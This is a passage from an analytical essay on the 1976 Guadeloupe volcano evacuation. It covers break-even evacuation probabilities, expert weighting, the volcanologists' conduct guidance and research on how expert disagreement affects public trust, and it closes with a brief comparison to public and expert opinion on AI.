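But they also knew that by 2007 magma had followed steam explosions at Mount St. Helens and three other volcanoes, which could have raised their estimates. Hincks and colleagues admit that the group found it impossible to return to the thinking of 1976, and that a 1979 analysis of the earthquakes may have influenced them. Some of the group also had ties to the case. Aspinall had helped monitor the volcano in 1976, and Komorowski had later directed the observatory. None of this shows that they were biased.

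A fairer test would have been to give volcanologists the 1976 data without naming the volcano, mixed with data from other crises, some of which ended in magmatic eruptions. That would be difficult because the case is so famous. The study describes its elicitation as "rather perfunctory" and says that more experts would have been preferable and that the probability of a blast in particular may be too high.

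The calm outcome is weaker evidence about whether the evacuation was justified than it seems. Woo, a specialist in catastrophe risk, warns in *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* (2018) that people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes. His main example is Montserrat, where volcanic unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s ended without an eruption. If each episode had a one in five chance of leading to an eruption, the chance of at least one eruption would have been 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Three quiet endings in a row would have been about as likely as not, so they were poor grounds for thinking that the volcano was harmless.

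Woo cites a retrospective study of the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius, which killed between 3,000 and 6,000 people. Using surviving historical accounts, the researchers put the probability of an eruption at up to 10 per cent about a month beforehand, and at more than 30 per cent in the last seven to ten days. They used a different method from the one for Guadeloupe, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, a probability of 30 or 40 per cent can be followed by a disaster or by very little, and one outcome cannot show whether the figure was too high.

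### The break-even probability

Whether 12.5 or 40 per cent justified the evacuation depends on what the evacuation cost and how many lives it might have saved. In *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, Woo (2008) based his answer on the proportion of evacuees who would owe their lives to the order. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) gives the full calculation.

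An evacuation costs C. If officials do not order one and the eruption comes, the loss is L. Evacuating is worthwhile if the probability of the eruption multiplied by L is greater than C, so the break-even probability is C/L. Now let R be the average cost per evacuee, V the value placed on a life, and E the share of evacuees who would have died without the order. The number of evacuees appears in both C and L and cancels out:

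break-even probability = R / (E × V)

To estimate V, Marzocchi and Woo use an Italian programme that offered families 30,000 euros, or about 8,600 euros per person, to move away from Vesuvius permanently. They estimate that a long-term resident has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implies a value of about 860,000 euros per life. They use 800,000 euros as a minimum, equal to about 25 years of Italian output per head. A three-month evacuation costs about 8,000 euros per person, so if it would save the lives of a tenth of the evacuees, the break-even probability is 10 per cent.

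The paper points out that a scientist may regard a 10 per cent chance of an eruption as low, while someone living under the volcano may find it intolerable. An evacuation can therefore be right even when an eruption is unlikely.

These figures for Guadeloupe are only illustrative. Sixty per cent of a year's output for 325,000 people, divided among 73,600 evacuees, is about 2.65 years of output per head for each evacuee. This result changes in proportion to the population assumed. The value of a life is far less certain. Marzocchi and Woo's minimum is 25 years of output per head, while Woo's 2018 paper uses a Japanese figure of 10 million dollars, or roughly 250 years. A value of 100 years lies between them.

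| Value of a life (years of output per head) | Break-even if half would have died | Break-even if a tenth would have died |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21% | over 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 27% |
| 250 | 2% | 11% |

If a life is valued at 25 years of output, the lowest value, and a tenth of the evacuees were at stake, even a certain eruption would not have justified the cost. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a reason to doubt either the 25 years or the 60 per cent cost estimate. If the evacuation cost only six months of output per evacuee, the probability thresholds with a life valued at 100 years fall from 5 and 27 per cent to 1 and 5 per cent.

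The other big unknown is the share of people who would have died. A death toll like Pelée's, about 28,000, would be 38 per cent of the 73,600. With the middle value for a life, that gives a break-even probability of about 7 per cent. For Vesuvius, Marzocchi and Woo assume that a pyroclastic flow would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the area, because flows usually run down one side of a volcano. Some people would also have left without an order, as 25,000 did on 8 July, so their survival shouldn't be counted as a benefit of the order. A share well below half therefore seems more realistic, even for a severe eruption.

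The probability and the death toll also have to refer to the same kind of eruption. Tomblin's 12.5 per cent was for a large eruption, so it may be appropriate to assume that a high share of people would have died. The network's 0.4 covers every magmatic eruption, including ones that might have killed few people or none, so combining it with the death toll of Saint-Pierre would be a mistake.

On 10 August, Tomblin's estimate of the chance of a large eruption was above the 7 per cent needed to justify evacuation for a disaster on the scale of Pelée, but well below the 27 per cent needed if only a tenth would have died. If the later report of fresh glass was about three and a half times more likely with magma than without, it would have raised his probability of magma from 25 to about 53 per cent, and of a large eruption to about 27 per cent. Reaching the prefect's near certainty would have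 required a likelihood ratio of 70,000. The report was false, but nobody had shown that by 15 August.

The evacuation order therefore looks defensible on cost-benefit grounds under most of these assumptions, but not all. The French President's "zero risk" policy, which required no such reasoning, amounts to setting the break-even probability at zero.

### Ordering the evacuation and prolonging it

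The prefect could also have waited for more evidence. Marzocchi and Woo compare the chance that the threat will fall, making evacuation unnecessary, with the chance that it will rise and the delay will leave more people behind. If both are equally likely, officials should evacuate once waiting would increase the share of people left behind by more than the break-even probability. With a break-even probability of 7 per cent, a delay that left behind another 5,200 of the zone's 73,600 people would have been too long. The last 40,000 evacuees needed about twelve hours to get out, so waiting was hard to justify if magma could have arrived with less than a day's notice.

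This argument applies less well to the edges of the zone. For Vesuvius, Marzocchi and Woo treat the inner and outer zones separately. Only a rarer, larger eruption would threaten the outer zone, and an evacuation would save a smaller share of its residents, so the break-even probability there is higher. Their calculation supports excluding the outer zone from the emergency plan. By the same reasoning, the prefect may have been right to evacuate Saint-Claude but wrong to evacuate Capesterre, although he could not easily have known that on 15 August without the official hazard map.

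Keeping people away was a separate decision, which he should have judged by the cost and danger of each further month. If the cost of 2.65 years of output per evacuee were spread evenly over the three and a half months of the order, each month would have cost about 0.76 years. With a life valued at 100 years of output and a death toll like Pelée's, another month was worthwhile if the chance of such an eruption that month was above 2 per cent. If only a tenth of the evacuees would have died, the threshold was nearly 8 per cent.

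After the 19 September correction about the glass, Tomblin's estimate from before the mistake would have been a reasonable starting point. If his 12.5 per cent covered three months, it comes to about 4 per cent a month. The gas and tilt results of late September should have lowered that, perhaps to around the 2 per cent threshold. On these assumptions, continuing the full evacuation into October was at best a close call, and if a tenth is the better guess for the death toll, it was a clear mistake. The international panel's later approval of the August order does not settle this, because extending an evacuation is a separate decision from ordering one.

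The network is little help in judging whether keeping people away was justified. Its probability of a magmatic eruption stayed high until the end of November, but it calculates the probability for each date without using earlier observations. Weeks of explosions without any magma should have counted as some evidence that none was coming, and this method leaves that evidence out.

Cheaper precautions are worthwhile at much lower probabilities. Woo gives the example of Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed at least 58 people in September 2014. He values a lost day on the mountain at about 100 dollars per hiker. At that price, closing the summit would have been justified if the chance of an eruption that day was above 1 in 4,000.

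In Guadeloupe, the equivalent was to let people work in the zone by day and make them sleep elsewhere. Workers could be there from 5.30 a.m. to 6 p.m., so the night-time ban roughly halved their exposure while allowing much of the economy to restart. People with no reason to enter the zone avoided the danger altogether. That makes the prefect's gradual reopening from 6 September easier to defend than either a full return or a full evacuation that month. But families still had to live away from home, and any harm to Basse-Terre's businesses probably grew the longer their customers stayed away.

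Sending everyone home also carried risk. The final reopening on 1 December came less than five months after the first explosion, while at Unzen in 1990–91 magma erupted about six months after the steam explosions began.

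## How volcanologists changed their handling of disagreement

Richard Fiske helped measure ground tilt at La Soufrière in 1976 and sat on the panel that reviewed the crisis. He also studied the region's next major eruption, at Soufrière of Saint Vincent in April 1979. In 1984 he compared the two crises in a book chapter called *Volcanologists, journalists, and the concerned local public*, focusing on how these three groups had dealt with one another. They had done so badly in Guadeloupe and much better on Saint Vincent.

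In Guadeloupe, scientists from several institutions advised the prefect, and the best-known of them gave journalists conflicting forecasts. On Saint Vincent, the seismic research unit from Trinidad led the scientific work, and visitors such as Fiske worked alongside it. Journalists had no rival team of similar standing to quote against the unit.

But Saint Vincent was also an easier case. Lava had grown in the crater as recently as 1971–72, and in 1979 the volcano erupted fresh magma within about a day of the first strong earthquakes, so nobody had to spend weeks arguing over whether magma was coming. The scientists were also better prepared because Fiske and J. B. Shepherd had begun measuring the volcano's deformation in 1977, according to the Smithsonian's publication list for its *Mineral Sciences Staff*. So the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to teamwork.

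Not everyone agreed in 1979 either. *Tense eye on volcano* (The Press, 17 April 1979) contrasts a reassuring official statement with the view of some observers that the volcano would probably erupt again. Those observers were right, as explosions continued until 26 April.

*Overview and Recommendations*, the introduction to the National Academies Press book that contains Fiske's chapter, draws lessons from the Caribbean crises and Mount St. Helens. It says that differences of opinion were inevitable, but that conflicting forecasts encouraged panic or apathy. It says scientists without up-to-date information should stay out of the press. It also warns against several government bodies issuing their own statements, because even small differences in wording can cause distrust.

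The same introduction reports evidence against Tazieff's claim in the 1976 dispute that no known volcanic catastrophe had come at the very start of an eruption. In the Smithsonian's catalogue of more than 5,000 eruptions, the most violent phase came anywhere from the beginning to several years later. The catalogue could settle this part of the dispute, which better coordination would not have done.

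### The 1999 guidance

Similar quarrels broke out in the 1990s. *Volcanoes: Eruption Roulette*, a 1996 Los Angeles Times report, describes one over Popocatépetl in Mexico. Stanley Williams, an American volcanologist, said the volcano might soon become dangerously explosive, and the director of Mexico's disaster prevention centre called him "irresponsible". A month later, Williams had to acknowledge that the volcano had quietened.

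On Montserrat, a team from the US Geological Survey advised evacuating the capital, Plymouth, while the Trinidad scientist in charge of monitoring was doubtful at first. The authorities ordered three evacuations and lifted part of the third in mid-July 1996. The chief minister explained that scientists now considered the volcano's explosive potential "minimal", but it exploded violently two months later.

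IAVCEI, the international association of volcanologists, set up a subcommittee because of what it called damaging and mostly avoidable strains between colleagues. Two of its members, Shigeo Aramaki and Franco Barberi, had been on the 1976 panel with Fiske. The subcommittee invited comments by email in late 1996 and at a public forum in Mexico in 1997, then published its advice in *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises* (Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues, 1999).

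They wanted each observatory to write a plan before any crisis, setting out who leads, who speaks and how the team makes decisions. The leader should have leadership skills, since teams too often choose one only for scientific ability. Scientists should share all their data promptly and settle their differences in frequent team meetings, without journalists present. One or two spokespeople should then give the team's view to the public.

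A team could speak with "one voice" even if its members disagreed. If serious differences remained, the team was to keep several hypotheses open, gather data that could decide between them, and have a neutral leader or spokesperson explain the disagreement in public. Newhall and colleagues thought that scientists should generally acknowledge uncertainty, but noted that people in some countries take it for incompetence, while people in others see perfect agreement as a sign of a cover-up.

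The rules for visitors were stricter. Scientists who wanted to come should ask the local team first and stay away if it refused or did not reply. Funding agencies should require evidence of an invitation before paying for the trip. Once there, visitors should generally make no public statements. A visitor who could not accept the team's conclusion on an important matter should first ask the team to acknowledge the opposing view publicly and let the visitor explain it alongside the team's own. If the team refused, the visitor had to decide whether speaking out would do more good than harm.

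The authors left out the names of volcanoes and people when describing past problems, but named Guadeloupe. They cited it as a case where scientists disagreed about how severe and how certain the danger was, and listed five editorials in which the argument had continued until 1979. Tomblin and four members of the 1976 panel were among the writers. Much of the advice seems to fit that crisis.

| Guadeloupe, 1976 | Advice from 1999 |
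|---|---|
| The French President asked for "zero risk" | Ask officials not to seek it, because it would mean permanently evacuating the area around every potentially active volcano |
| Tazieff took a "categorical" position to get people home sooner | Never deliberately understate or overstate the hazard |
| Brousse announced an explosion of "30 Mt" | Have colleagues review every estimate of danger |
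| Westercamp's hazard report used terms such as "very probable" | Use probabilities, because people understand such words differently |
| The official position took about five weeks to change after the correction about the glass | Change the alert level as soon as the evidence warrants it |

"Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises" assumes that there is usually a primary local team, which outsiders can join or leave alone. This rule would have been hard to apply in 1976, because Tazieff, Brousse and Allègre all had official roles and each could reasonably have regarded himself as part of the primary team. The paper recognises that sometimes nobody has clear responsibility, and advises the separate groups to meet often and share results. That would have helped in 1976, but it would not have decided who spoke for them all.

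### The objection and the reply

The following year, two American geologists, Geist and Garcia, objected to the guidance in *Role of science and independent research during volcanic eruptions* (2000). They accepted that scientists should be civil and cooperate with the team responsible for public safety, and that outsiders should not issue their own predictions or warnings. But they thought the rules treated outside scientists mainly as a burden and would shut out useful research.

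Much of Geist and Garcia's case concerned chance discoveries. At Mount St. Helens in 1980, many of the important photographs and observations of the collapsing mountain came from people with no connection to the official team who happened to be in the right place. No manager could have selected them in advance, yet their records helped scientists to recognise giant avalanches as a worldwide hazard. Geist and Garcia also doubted that a busy team leader could judge research outside his or her own field.

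They also complained that the rules lacked examples, so readers could not tell whether a rule addressed a common problem or a personal quarrel. They pointed out that scientists may disagree for good reasons, and proposed bringing outside researchers into the team's discussions, where those researchers could make their case and would have less reason to take it to the press.

In their *Reply* (2000), Newhall, Aramaki and the rest of the subcommittee stressed that compliance was voluntary and that they wanted outsiders to join the team. They objected to work that publicly competed with it. They still refused to name cases, because they expected endless arguments about the details, but they assured readers that every problem on their list had occurred at least twice. They disagreed among themselves about whether funding agencies should "require" an invitation, because some members found the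 word too strong.

The two sides had fairly similar views on disagreement itself. The subcommittee believed that officials deserve to know the main points on which scientists differ. Its members objected to debating those points in the media, where in their experience a dispute soon becomes a contest between personalities. They also acknowledged "the dangers in censorship of ideas".

Guadeloupe is a good test of that danger. If the scientists had spoken with one voice in mid-September 1976, it would probably have been that of Allègre and Aubert, whose official report ruled out any optimistic interpretation at a time when the false reports of fresh glass had not yet been corrected. Tazieff would have had to argue his case in private with Allègre, who was removing him from his post. The 1999 rules would have let him ask for his view to be heard but not insist on it. The scheme needs a neutral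 leader, and there was none in 1976 until Steinmetz took over the IPGP team.

Laboratory work at Los Alamos, rather than Tazieff's public statements, corrected the mistake about the glass. This suggests that independent analysis of the samples deserves firmer protection than independent public comment.

In 2016 the association published further guidelines, with more emphasis on the boundary between science and government. They covered the role of scientists before, during and after a crisis, how far scientists should take part in the authorities' decisions, and when scientists might be legally liable.

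### Scoring the experts

A team that must give a single view needs a way to combine its members' differing opinions. Newhall and colleagues suggested that each member estimate the probability of every possible outcome, and that the team merge the estimates into a joint forecast that everyone would support. The simplest method is to average the estimates. In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft in the Netherlands, set out his method of giving more weight to experts who had proved good at judging their own uncertainty.

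The organiser first gives the experts about ten test questions from their field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that they think the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

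These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The calibration score measures how well the expert's results match those shares. If s is the actual share of true answers in a band and p is the expected share, the mismatch is the sum over the four bands of

s × ln(s / p)

The organiser multiplies this by twice the number of questions and compares the result with a standard curve for this kind of test, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means the expert's ranges are unreliable.

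An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so a second score, informativeness, measures how narrow the ranges are compared with a flat spread over all plausible answers. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organiser usually gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off.

Suppose three volcanologists answer ten test questions, and the cut-off is 0.05. The informativeness scores are invented, and the calibration scores are calculated from the formula.

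| Expert | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 85% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 15% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

For expert A, the mismatch is 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly 83 per cent of the time. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but the truth fell outside them six times out of ten, instead of the expected one or so. The cut-off therefore gives C no weight, and even without it C would have received less than 1 per cent.

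The organiser now asks the real question, which is how likely a magmatic eruption is in the next three months. A answers 10 per cent, B 30 per cent and C 80 per cent. The plain average is 40 per cent, while the weighted average is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 30, or 13 per cent. The difference could decide an evacuation, because the plain average is above both break-even probabilities worked out earlier for Guadeloupe (7 per cent for a high death toll and 27 per cent for a lower one), while the weighted average is above only the first. In practice the experts usually give ranges here too, and the organiser combines the whole ranges.

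### Montserrat

The best-known use of the method at a volcano began on Montserrat in 1995. Willy Aspinall, who had helped monitor La Soufrière in 1976, introduced it soon after Soufrière Hills became active. Scientists there used it to estimate the chances of different kinds of eruption and to advise on alert levels, and from 1997 a panel used it to regularly assess the risk to the island's population. Newhall and colleagues called it "an interesting trial" and noted that the government was taking the results into account.

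Unlike in 1976, the scientists on Montserrat could disagree without each having to win the argument in public, and officials received a number they could weigh against the downsides of acting.

But a number helps only if the people who need it receive it and can act on it. The chief minister's statement of July 1996 gave the public the word "minimal" instead of a number. The Los Angeles Times also reported that residents had begun slipping back into the evacuated capital as the weeks passed. On 25 June 1997, pyroclastic flows killed 19 people in an area the authorities had closed.

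### Where the scores can mislead

In the example, the truth fell outside expert A's range on two test questions and outside expert B's on four, yet A has more than five times B's weight. By the definition of the score, one in ten perfectly calibrated experts would do as badly as B through bad luck. More test questions would make the weights steadier, but scientists may not have time to answer them during a crisis.

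The test questions may also have little to do with the real one. An organiser needs questions with known answers, such as how long past earthquake swarms lasted or how far ash travelled. The scientists want to know whether magma will reach the surface at a volcano that has not produced any for centuries. Someone could be very good at the first kind of question and no better than anyone else at the second. The test is still useful for showing who habitually gives ranges that are too narrow, but it is less relevant to a disagreement over what is happening underground.

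Pooling can also hide a split between two camps of experts. If three experts put the chance of an eruption at 5 per cent and three put it at 75 per cent, equal weighting gives 40 per cent, a figure that none of them believes. Six experts who all put the chance at about 40 per cent would produce the same result. Something similar happened in the 2014 reanalysis of Guadeloupe, whose seven experts split four to three over what shallow earthquakes meant.

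An official who has to decide that day, and has no reason to prefer either camp, can still use the 40 per cent. But the two groups of six need different next steps. If everyone is unsure, more monitoring of every kind may help. Two camps probably disagree about a particular assumption, and the best use of the next week is to find and test it. The team should therefore report the individual answers and reasons along with the average. It should also be careful about the promise to support the joint result, because an expert whose own estimate is 5 per cent can honestly accept 40 per cent as the outcome of a fair procedure, but not present it as a personal opinion.

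### Santorini, 2025

Earthquakes near the Greek island of Santorini in early 2025 raised the old question again. Scientists had noticed the ground swelling inside Santorini's caldera, the large flooded crater at its centre, in the second half of 2024. From late January, thousands of earthquakes struck under the sea to the north-east, around the uninhabited islet of Anydros. There were good precedents for both a fault and a volcano as the cause. A fault in the same area had produced an earthquake of well over magnitude 7 and a tsunami in 1956, and Kolumbo, an underwater volcano between Santorini and Anydros, had a deadly eruption in 1650.

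Two official expert committees, one for earthquakes and one for volcanoes, advised the Greek government. In the first days, the public message was that the shocks were tectonic, meaning they came from ordinary movement on faults, and were unrelated to Santorini's volcano. Gerasimos Papadopoulos, a prominent Greek seismologist, also called them tectonic, but warned that the danger was increasing as they grew stronger and more frequent. The most visible disagreement at that stage was about whether a larger earthquake was coming. As more data came in during February, other researchers argued that magma was moving.

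The authorities acted before scientists had agreed on a cause. They closed schools on Santorini and neighbouring islands, told people to avoid large indoor gatherings and some ports, sent in rescue teams, and declared a state of emergency on 6 February. They did not order an evacuation, but more than 11,000 people left, mostly by ferry and plane. The largest earthquake, on 10 February, had a magnitude of about 5.3. The activity then declined, and no eruption followed.

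Later research found that magma had caused the crisis. In September 2025, Marius Isken, Jens Karstens and colleagues reported in *Nature* that about 0.3 cubic kilometres of magma had risen through the crust and stopped roughly four kilometres below the seafloor. Santorini had sunk at the same time, which they took as evidence that Santorini and Kolumbo share a connected supply of magma. Two months later, in *Science*, Anthony Lomax, Stephen Hicks and colleagues used some 25,000 earthquakes to trace a sheet of magma about 30 kilometres long. They placed its main path more than ten kilometres down, so while the magma did move, it is less clear how close it came to erupting.

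The early statements were therefore too categorical. The earthquakes could come from ordinary rock fracture and still be caused by magma, as some of the scientists in Guadeloupe had argued. Under the 1999 guidance, the committees should have presented both explanations and said what evidence would decide between them. The error did little visible harm because a strong earthquake, a landslide or a tsunami was possible whether or not magma was driving the shocks, so the precautions made sense either way. Closing schools for a few weeks also costs far less than evacuating an island. In Guadeloupe in 1976, the prefect had made the much more expensive evacuation depend on whether magma was involved.

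## How the public reads disagreement among experts

Some people in Guadeloupe still regard the 1976 evacuation as unnecessary, or as precaution taken too far. Komorowski and colleagues write that the crisis became a metaphor for many frustrations on the island and left people doubting whether science could help with them. Twenty years after the crisis, Sabroux described a lasting doubt in the French Antilles about whether scientists can protect people there from volcanoes. Neither source cites a survey, so it isn't clear how many people feel this way.

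Guadeloupe was a French colony until 1946, and in 1976 a prefect appointed in Paris could still order people out of their homes. Sabroux writes that officials were obsessed with what happened in 1902, when, by his account, the authorities on Martinique kept a terrified population in Saint-Pierre by force. In 1976 officials ordered people to leave, and residents again had little say.

Sabroux also repeats a remark that the novelist Daniel Maximin attributed to a French intelligence official: the eruption must claim only one victim, the idea of independence. Sabroux warns that the wording may be invented, but the remark shows how a policy of protecting everyone could look like control. Money was another grievance. According to Sabroux, taxes paid for that year's drought damage, while the cost of the evacuation was left to "national solidarity".

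Local people distrusted Allègre but liked Tazieff, so "distrust of science" may be too broad a description. They seem to have distrusted scientists who spoke for the state more than scientists in general.

The case can't show that the experts' quarrel caused all this, because within the same few months people also waited for an eruption of magma that never came and lost income. Devès and Ribémont write that the controversy spread more easily as the losses became harder to bear, so even the effect of the quarrel depended partly on the economic damage.

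Some of the distrust also predated the dispute, since people already distrusted the government's plans for Basse-Terre in the spring of 1976. The previous steam eruption, in 1956, passed almost unnoticed, according to Sabroux. It was weaker and involved no mass evacuation, so comparing it with 1976 does not isolate the effect of the dispute. To isolate that effect, researchers need to show similar people the same claim with and without expert disagreement, and with no evacuation involved.

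### A range from one expert and a contradiction between two

Suppose a volcanologist says that the chance of a magmatic eruption is between 5 and 40 per cent. Listeners learn how uncertain the expert is, but they still have only one source to judge. If one volcanologist says 5 per cent and another says 40, the numbers are the same, but listeners have to decide whom to believe and may wonder whether one of them is incompetent or has something to gain.

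Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, compared these and other ways of expressing doubt. They collected 48 publications containing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. In each experiment, some people read a message about science that expressed uncertainty and others read a version that did not. Gustafson and Rice counted an effect as negative if the uncertainty made people believe the message less, find it less credible or become less willing to follow its advice.

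Disagreement among experts, or conflict in the evidence, had a negative effect in 17 of the publications and a positive effect in none. Ranges and probabilities had a positive effect in seven and a negative effect in none. Admitting a gap in knowledge had mixed results. Gustafson and Rice suggest that disagreement stands out because it is the only kind of uncertainty that gives people direct evidence against the claim.

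A count of results does not show how large the effects were, so the case against letting the public see experts disagree may be weaker than it looks. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, calculated average effect sizes from 43 articles with 62,895 participants in all. The table gives them as d, the difference between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

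| What the message expressed | Sense of uncertainty | Credibility | Attitude | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement or conflicting evidence | 0.41 | −0.08* | −0.12 | −0.12* |
| Gaps in knowledge | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.05* | −0.07* |
| A range or probability | 0.13 | −0.06* | −0.15 | 0.04* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

People clearly noticed disagreement, but it changed their attitudes very little. The average person who read about a disagreement had an attitude at about the 45th percentile of those who did not (d = −0.12). Disagreement and ranges had almost the same effect on credibility, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. The result for how ranges affect attitudes comes from only three studies.

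The two reviews disagree partly because they covered different experiments. Guo and colleagues included newer ones, many about COVID-19, and left out experiments that did not report enough statistics. Their averages are better estimates of the size of the effects and suggest that reading about one disagreement does little harm to scientists' credibility.

A negative effect in these experiments doesn't always mean the reader made a mistake. Someone who has heard one expert's claim and then learns that an equally qualified expert rejects it should be less sure of it. It would be worrying if people stopped trusting both experts or ignored the next warning, but experiments that measure reactions straight after a short text provide little evidence about whether they do.

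They are also much milder than what people in Guadeloupe went through. Gustafson and Rice excluded experiments that presented conflicting claims in separate messages, which is how the public followed the argument in 1976. Newspapers carried the dispute for months, and it became personal. The effects in the table may therefore understate the harm a long public quarrel can do.

### How an expert can state doubt

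The evidence is more reassuring when a single source states its own uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range made no clear difference to trust in the figure, but the vague sentence lowered it considerably (d = −0.75).

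Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number slightly (d = −0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in its source (d = −0.03). The vague sentence lowered both more (d = −0.55 for the number and −0.21 for the source). Words such as "estimated" did not lower trust, but mainly because readers did not take them as a sign of uncertainty.

The experiment on the BBC website used a real article about unemployment. Some readers saw a rate of 3.9 per cent, and others also saw that it could be between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did.

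In the experiment on immigration figures, people who opposed immigration started out trusting the numbers less, but reacted to the stated uncertainty much as everyone else did. In another experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not change how uncertain people thought the figure was. A range may preserve trust partly because readers don't consider how wide it is, so an official who needs to know whether the chance of disaster is 5 or 40 per cent will need more explanation than a range.

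Later evidence mostly supports the idea that a source can admit uncertainty without losing trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people. Showing a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Of these, 23 showed no clear effect in either direction.

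These averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent saw dishonesty and incompetence. An agency that gives ranges can expect complaints from that minority even if overall trust stays the same.

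Reactions may also differ between countries. Guo and colleagues found that stating uncertainty lowered credibility (d = −0.15) in countries where people are less comfortable with the unknown, as measured by a standard index, and made no difference elsewhere. This evidence is weak because most of the samples from the less comfortable countries came from a single study.

Most of these experiments concern statistics that readers don't have to act on, whereas people may have to leave home because of a volcanic forecast. Gustafson and Rice cite a closer example, an experiment on earthquake risk in which people trusted scientists more when the estimate came with an explanation of its limits.

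### Hard problem, bias or incompetence

The effect of a disagreement on trust probably also depends on why people think it is happening. *Why do scientists disagree?* (Dieckmann and Johnson, 2019) surveyed two online panels of American adults, of 605 and 373 people. Participants read about a real dispute between two groups of scientists and rated possible causes from 1 (never a cause of disagreements) to 5 (almost always). The first survey covered dark matter, marijuana and sea level rise, and the second salt in the diet and nanotechnology.

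Participants' answers fell into three groups: the scientists' methods and competence, their interests and values, and the difficulty of the subject. Participants did not distinguish using a different method from being less competent, or personal gain from personal values. This makes it harder for experts to convince the public that they honestly disagree over methods.

People did not clearly favor any of the three explanations. For all five disputes, each explanation's average rating was between 3.1 and 3.5, a little above "sometimes". People who rated one explanation highly also tended to rate the others highly.

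In the nanotechnology dispute, people who considered science less credible rated all three causes as more likely, and those more inclined to believe in conspiracies were more likely to blame interests and values. These links were fewer and weaker in the salt dispute. Dieckmann and Johnson had expected worldviews to matter less for salt because it is a familiar, everyday subject.

The surveys measured trust and explanations at the same time, so they cannot show which causes which. Still, they make it plausible that people who already distrust experts see a dispute as further reason for distrust. In Guadeloupe, those who suspected the government in the spring of 1976 could easily have read the August dispute that way.

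Experiments support part of this. In one that Gustafson and Rice describe, people read that scientists disagreed about the safety of vaccines. Those who supported vaccination became more supportive, and those who opposed it became less so. In another, researchers varied the share of experts who agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who did not. Gustafson and Rice suggest that the second group may have taken the agreement as a sign of collusion.

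Volcanologists' advice that experts speak with one voice may work well where people trust the observatory and badly where they already think the experts are covering something up. In Guadeloupe after 1976, a unanimous statement might have worried some people more than one that explained a disagreement.

### After a false alarm

Distrust matters most if it keeps people at home when they need to leave. Research on this "cry wolf" effect gives mixed results. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004. More people died where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, which suggests that some residents had stopped responding. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996 and found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had discouraged people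 from leaving for the second.

The difference may be partly due to how often warnings come. A household might get many tornado warnings in a few years but few hurricane evacuation orders. People can also see on a forecast map that a hurricane came close, which makes a miss easier to forgive.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes wrong. More false alarms made people trust the advice less and follow it less often, but reducing false alarms slightly did little good. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved people's decisions. If the same is true of volcanoes, telling residents the odds of an eruption may do more to keep their cooperation than trying to avoid a few false alarms.

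On Guadeloupe in 1976, Tazieff told the people who fled on 8 July that they should not have, yet five weeks later less than 3 per cent of those covered by the evacuation order refused to leave. The July episode had not made most people ignore warnings, although by August they could feel the earthquakes and see the ash themselves.

The longer evacuation could have had a different effect, because people lost far more from it. But the authorities have not had to order another full evacuation of La Soufrière, so no one has seen whether the distrust that Komorowski and colleagues describe would keep people from leaving. Some people who complain that experts exaggerated the danger in 1976 might still leave if the ground started shaking.

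### Disagreement about AI

The American public is less optimistic about AI than experts are. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. In Guadeloupe, many people came to suspect official experts of exaggerating a danger, whereas Americans who are more worried about AI than the experts may suspect the reassuring ones of hiding it.

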